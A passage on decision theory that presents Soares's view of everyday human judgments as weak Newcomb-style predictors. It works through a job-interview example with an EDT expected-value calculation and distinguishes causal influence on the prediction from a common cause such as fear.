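Soares has a different answer to people who think Newcomb's problem is too strange to matter. He argues that we constantly face weak predictors, namely each other. People form first impressions within moments, read expressions we can't fully control, and ask around about our reputations. They then decide whether to hire us, lend to us or share a flat with us, based partly on how they expect us to behave. If what they observe is correlated with what we will do, and they act on it, we are in a situation like Newcomb's problem. The perfect Omega only makes the structure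 easier to see.

In one of his examples, a candidate at a job interview can act boldly or timidly. If she comes across as confident, she gets a job worth $100,000 either way. If she comes across as shy, acting timidly gets her nothing, and acting boldly gets her laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10. So acting timidly never does worse than acting boldly, whatever impression she has made. But people who are going to act timidly tend to look shy beforehand, and people who are going to act boldly tend to look confident.

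Suppose her manner matches what she is about to do with probability R. Under EDT, acting boldly is then worth R × $100,000 − (1 − R) × $10, and acting timidly is worth (1 − R) × $100,000. Acting boldly is better if R is above about 0.500025, so even a very weak link between manner and behaviour would be enough.

The method of prediction matters here too. If deciding to be bold makes the candidate look more confident, she can influence the interviewer's prediction, as an agent can with an Omega that simulates her. But she may look shy because she is afraid of being laughed at, and the same fear may usually make people act timidly. Her manner would then predict her behaviour just as well, but only because the fear, like the gene, causes both. Deciding to be bold would not make her look less shy, so the interviewer would laugh at her.
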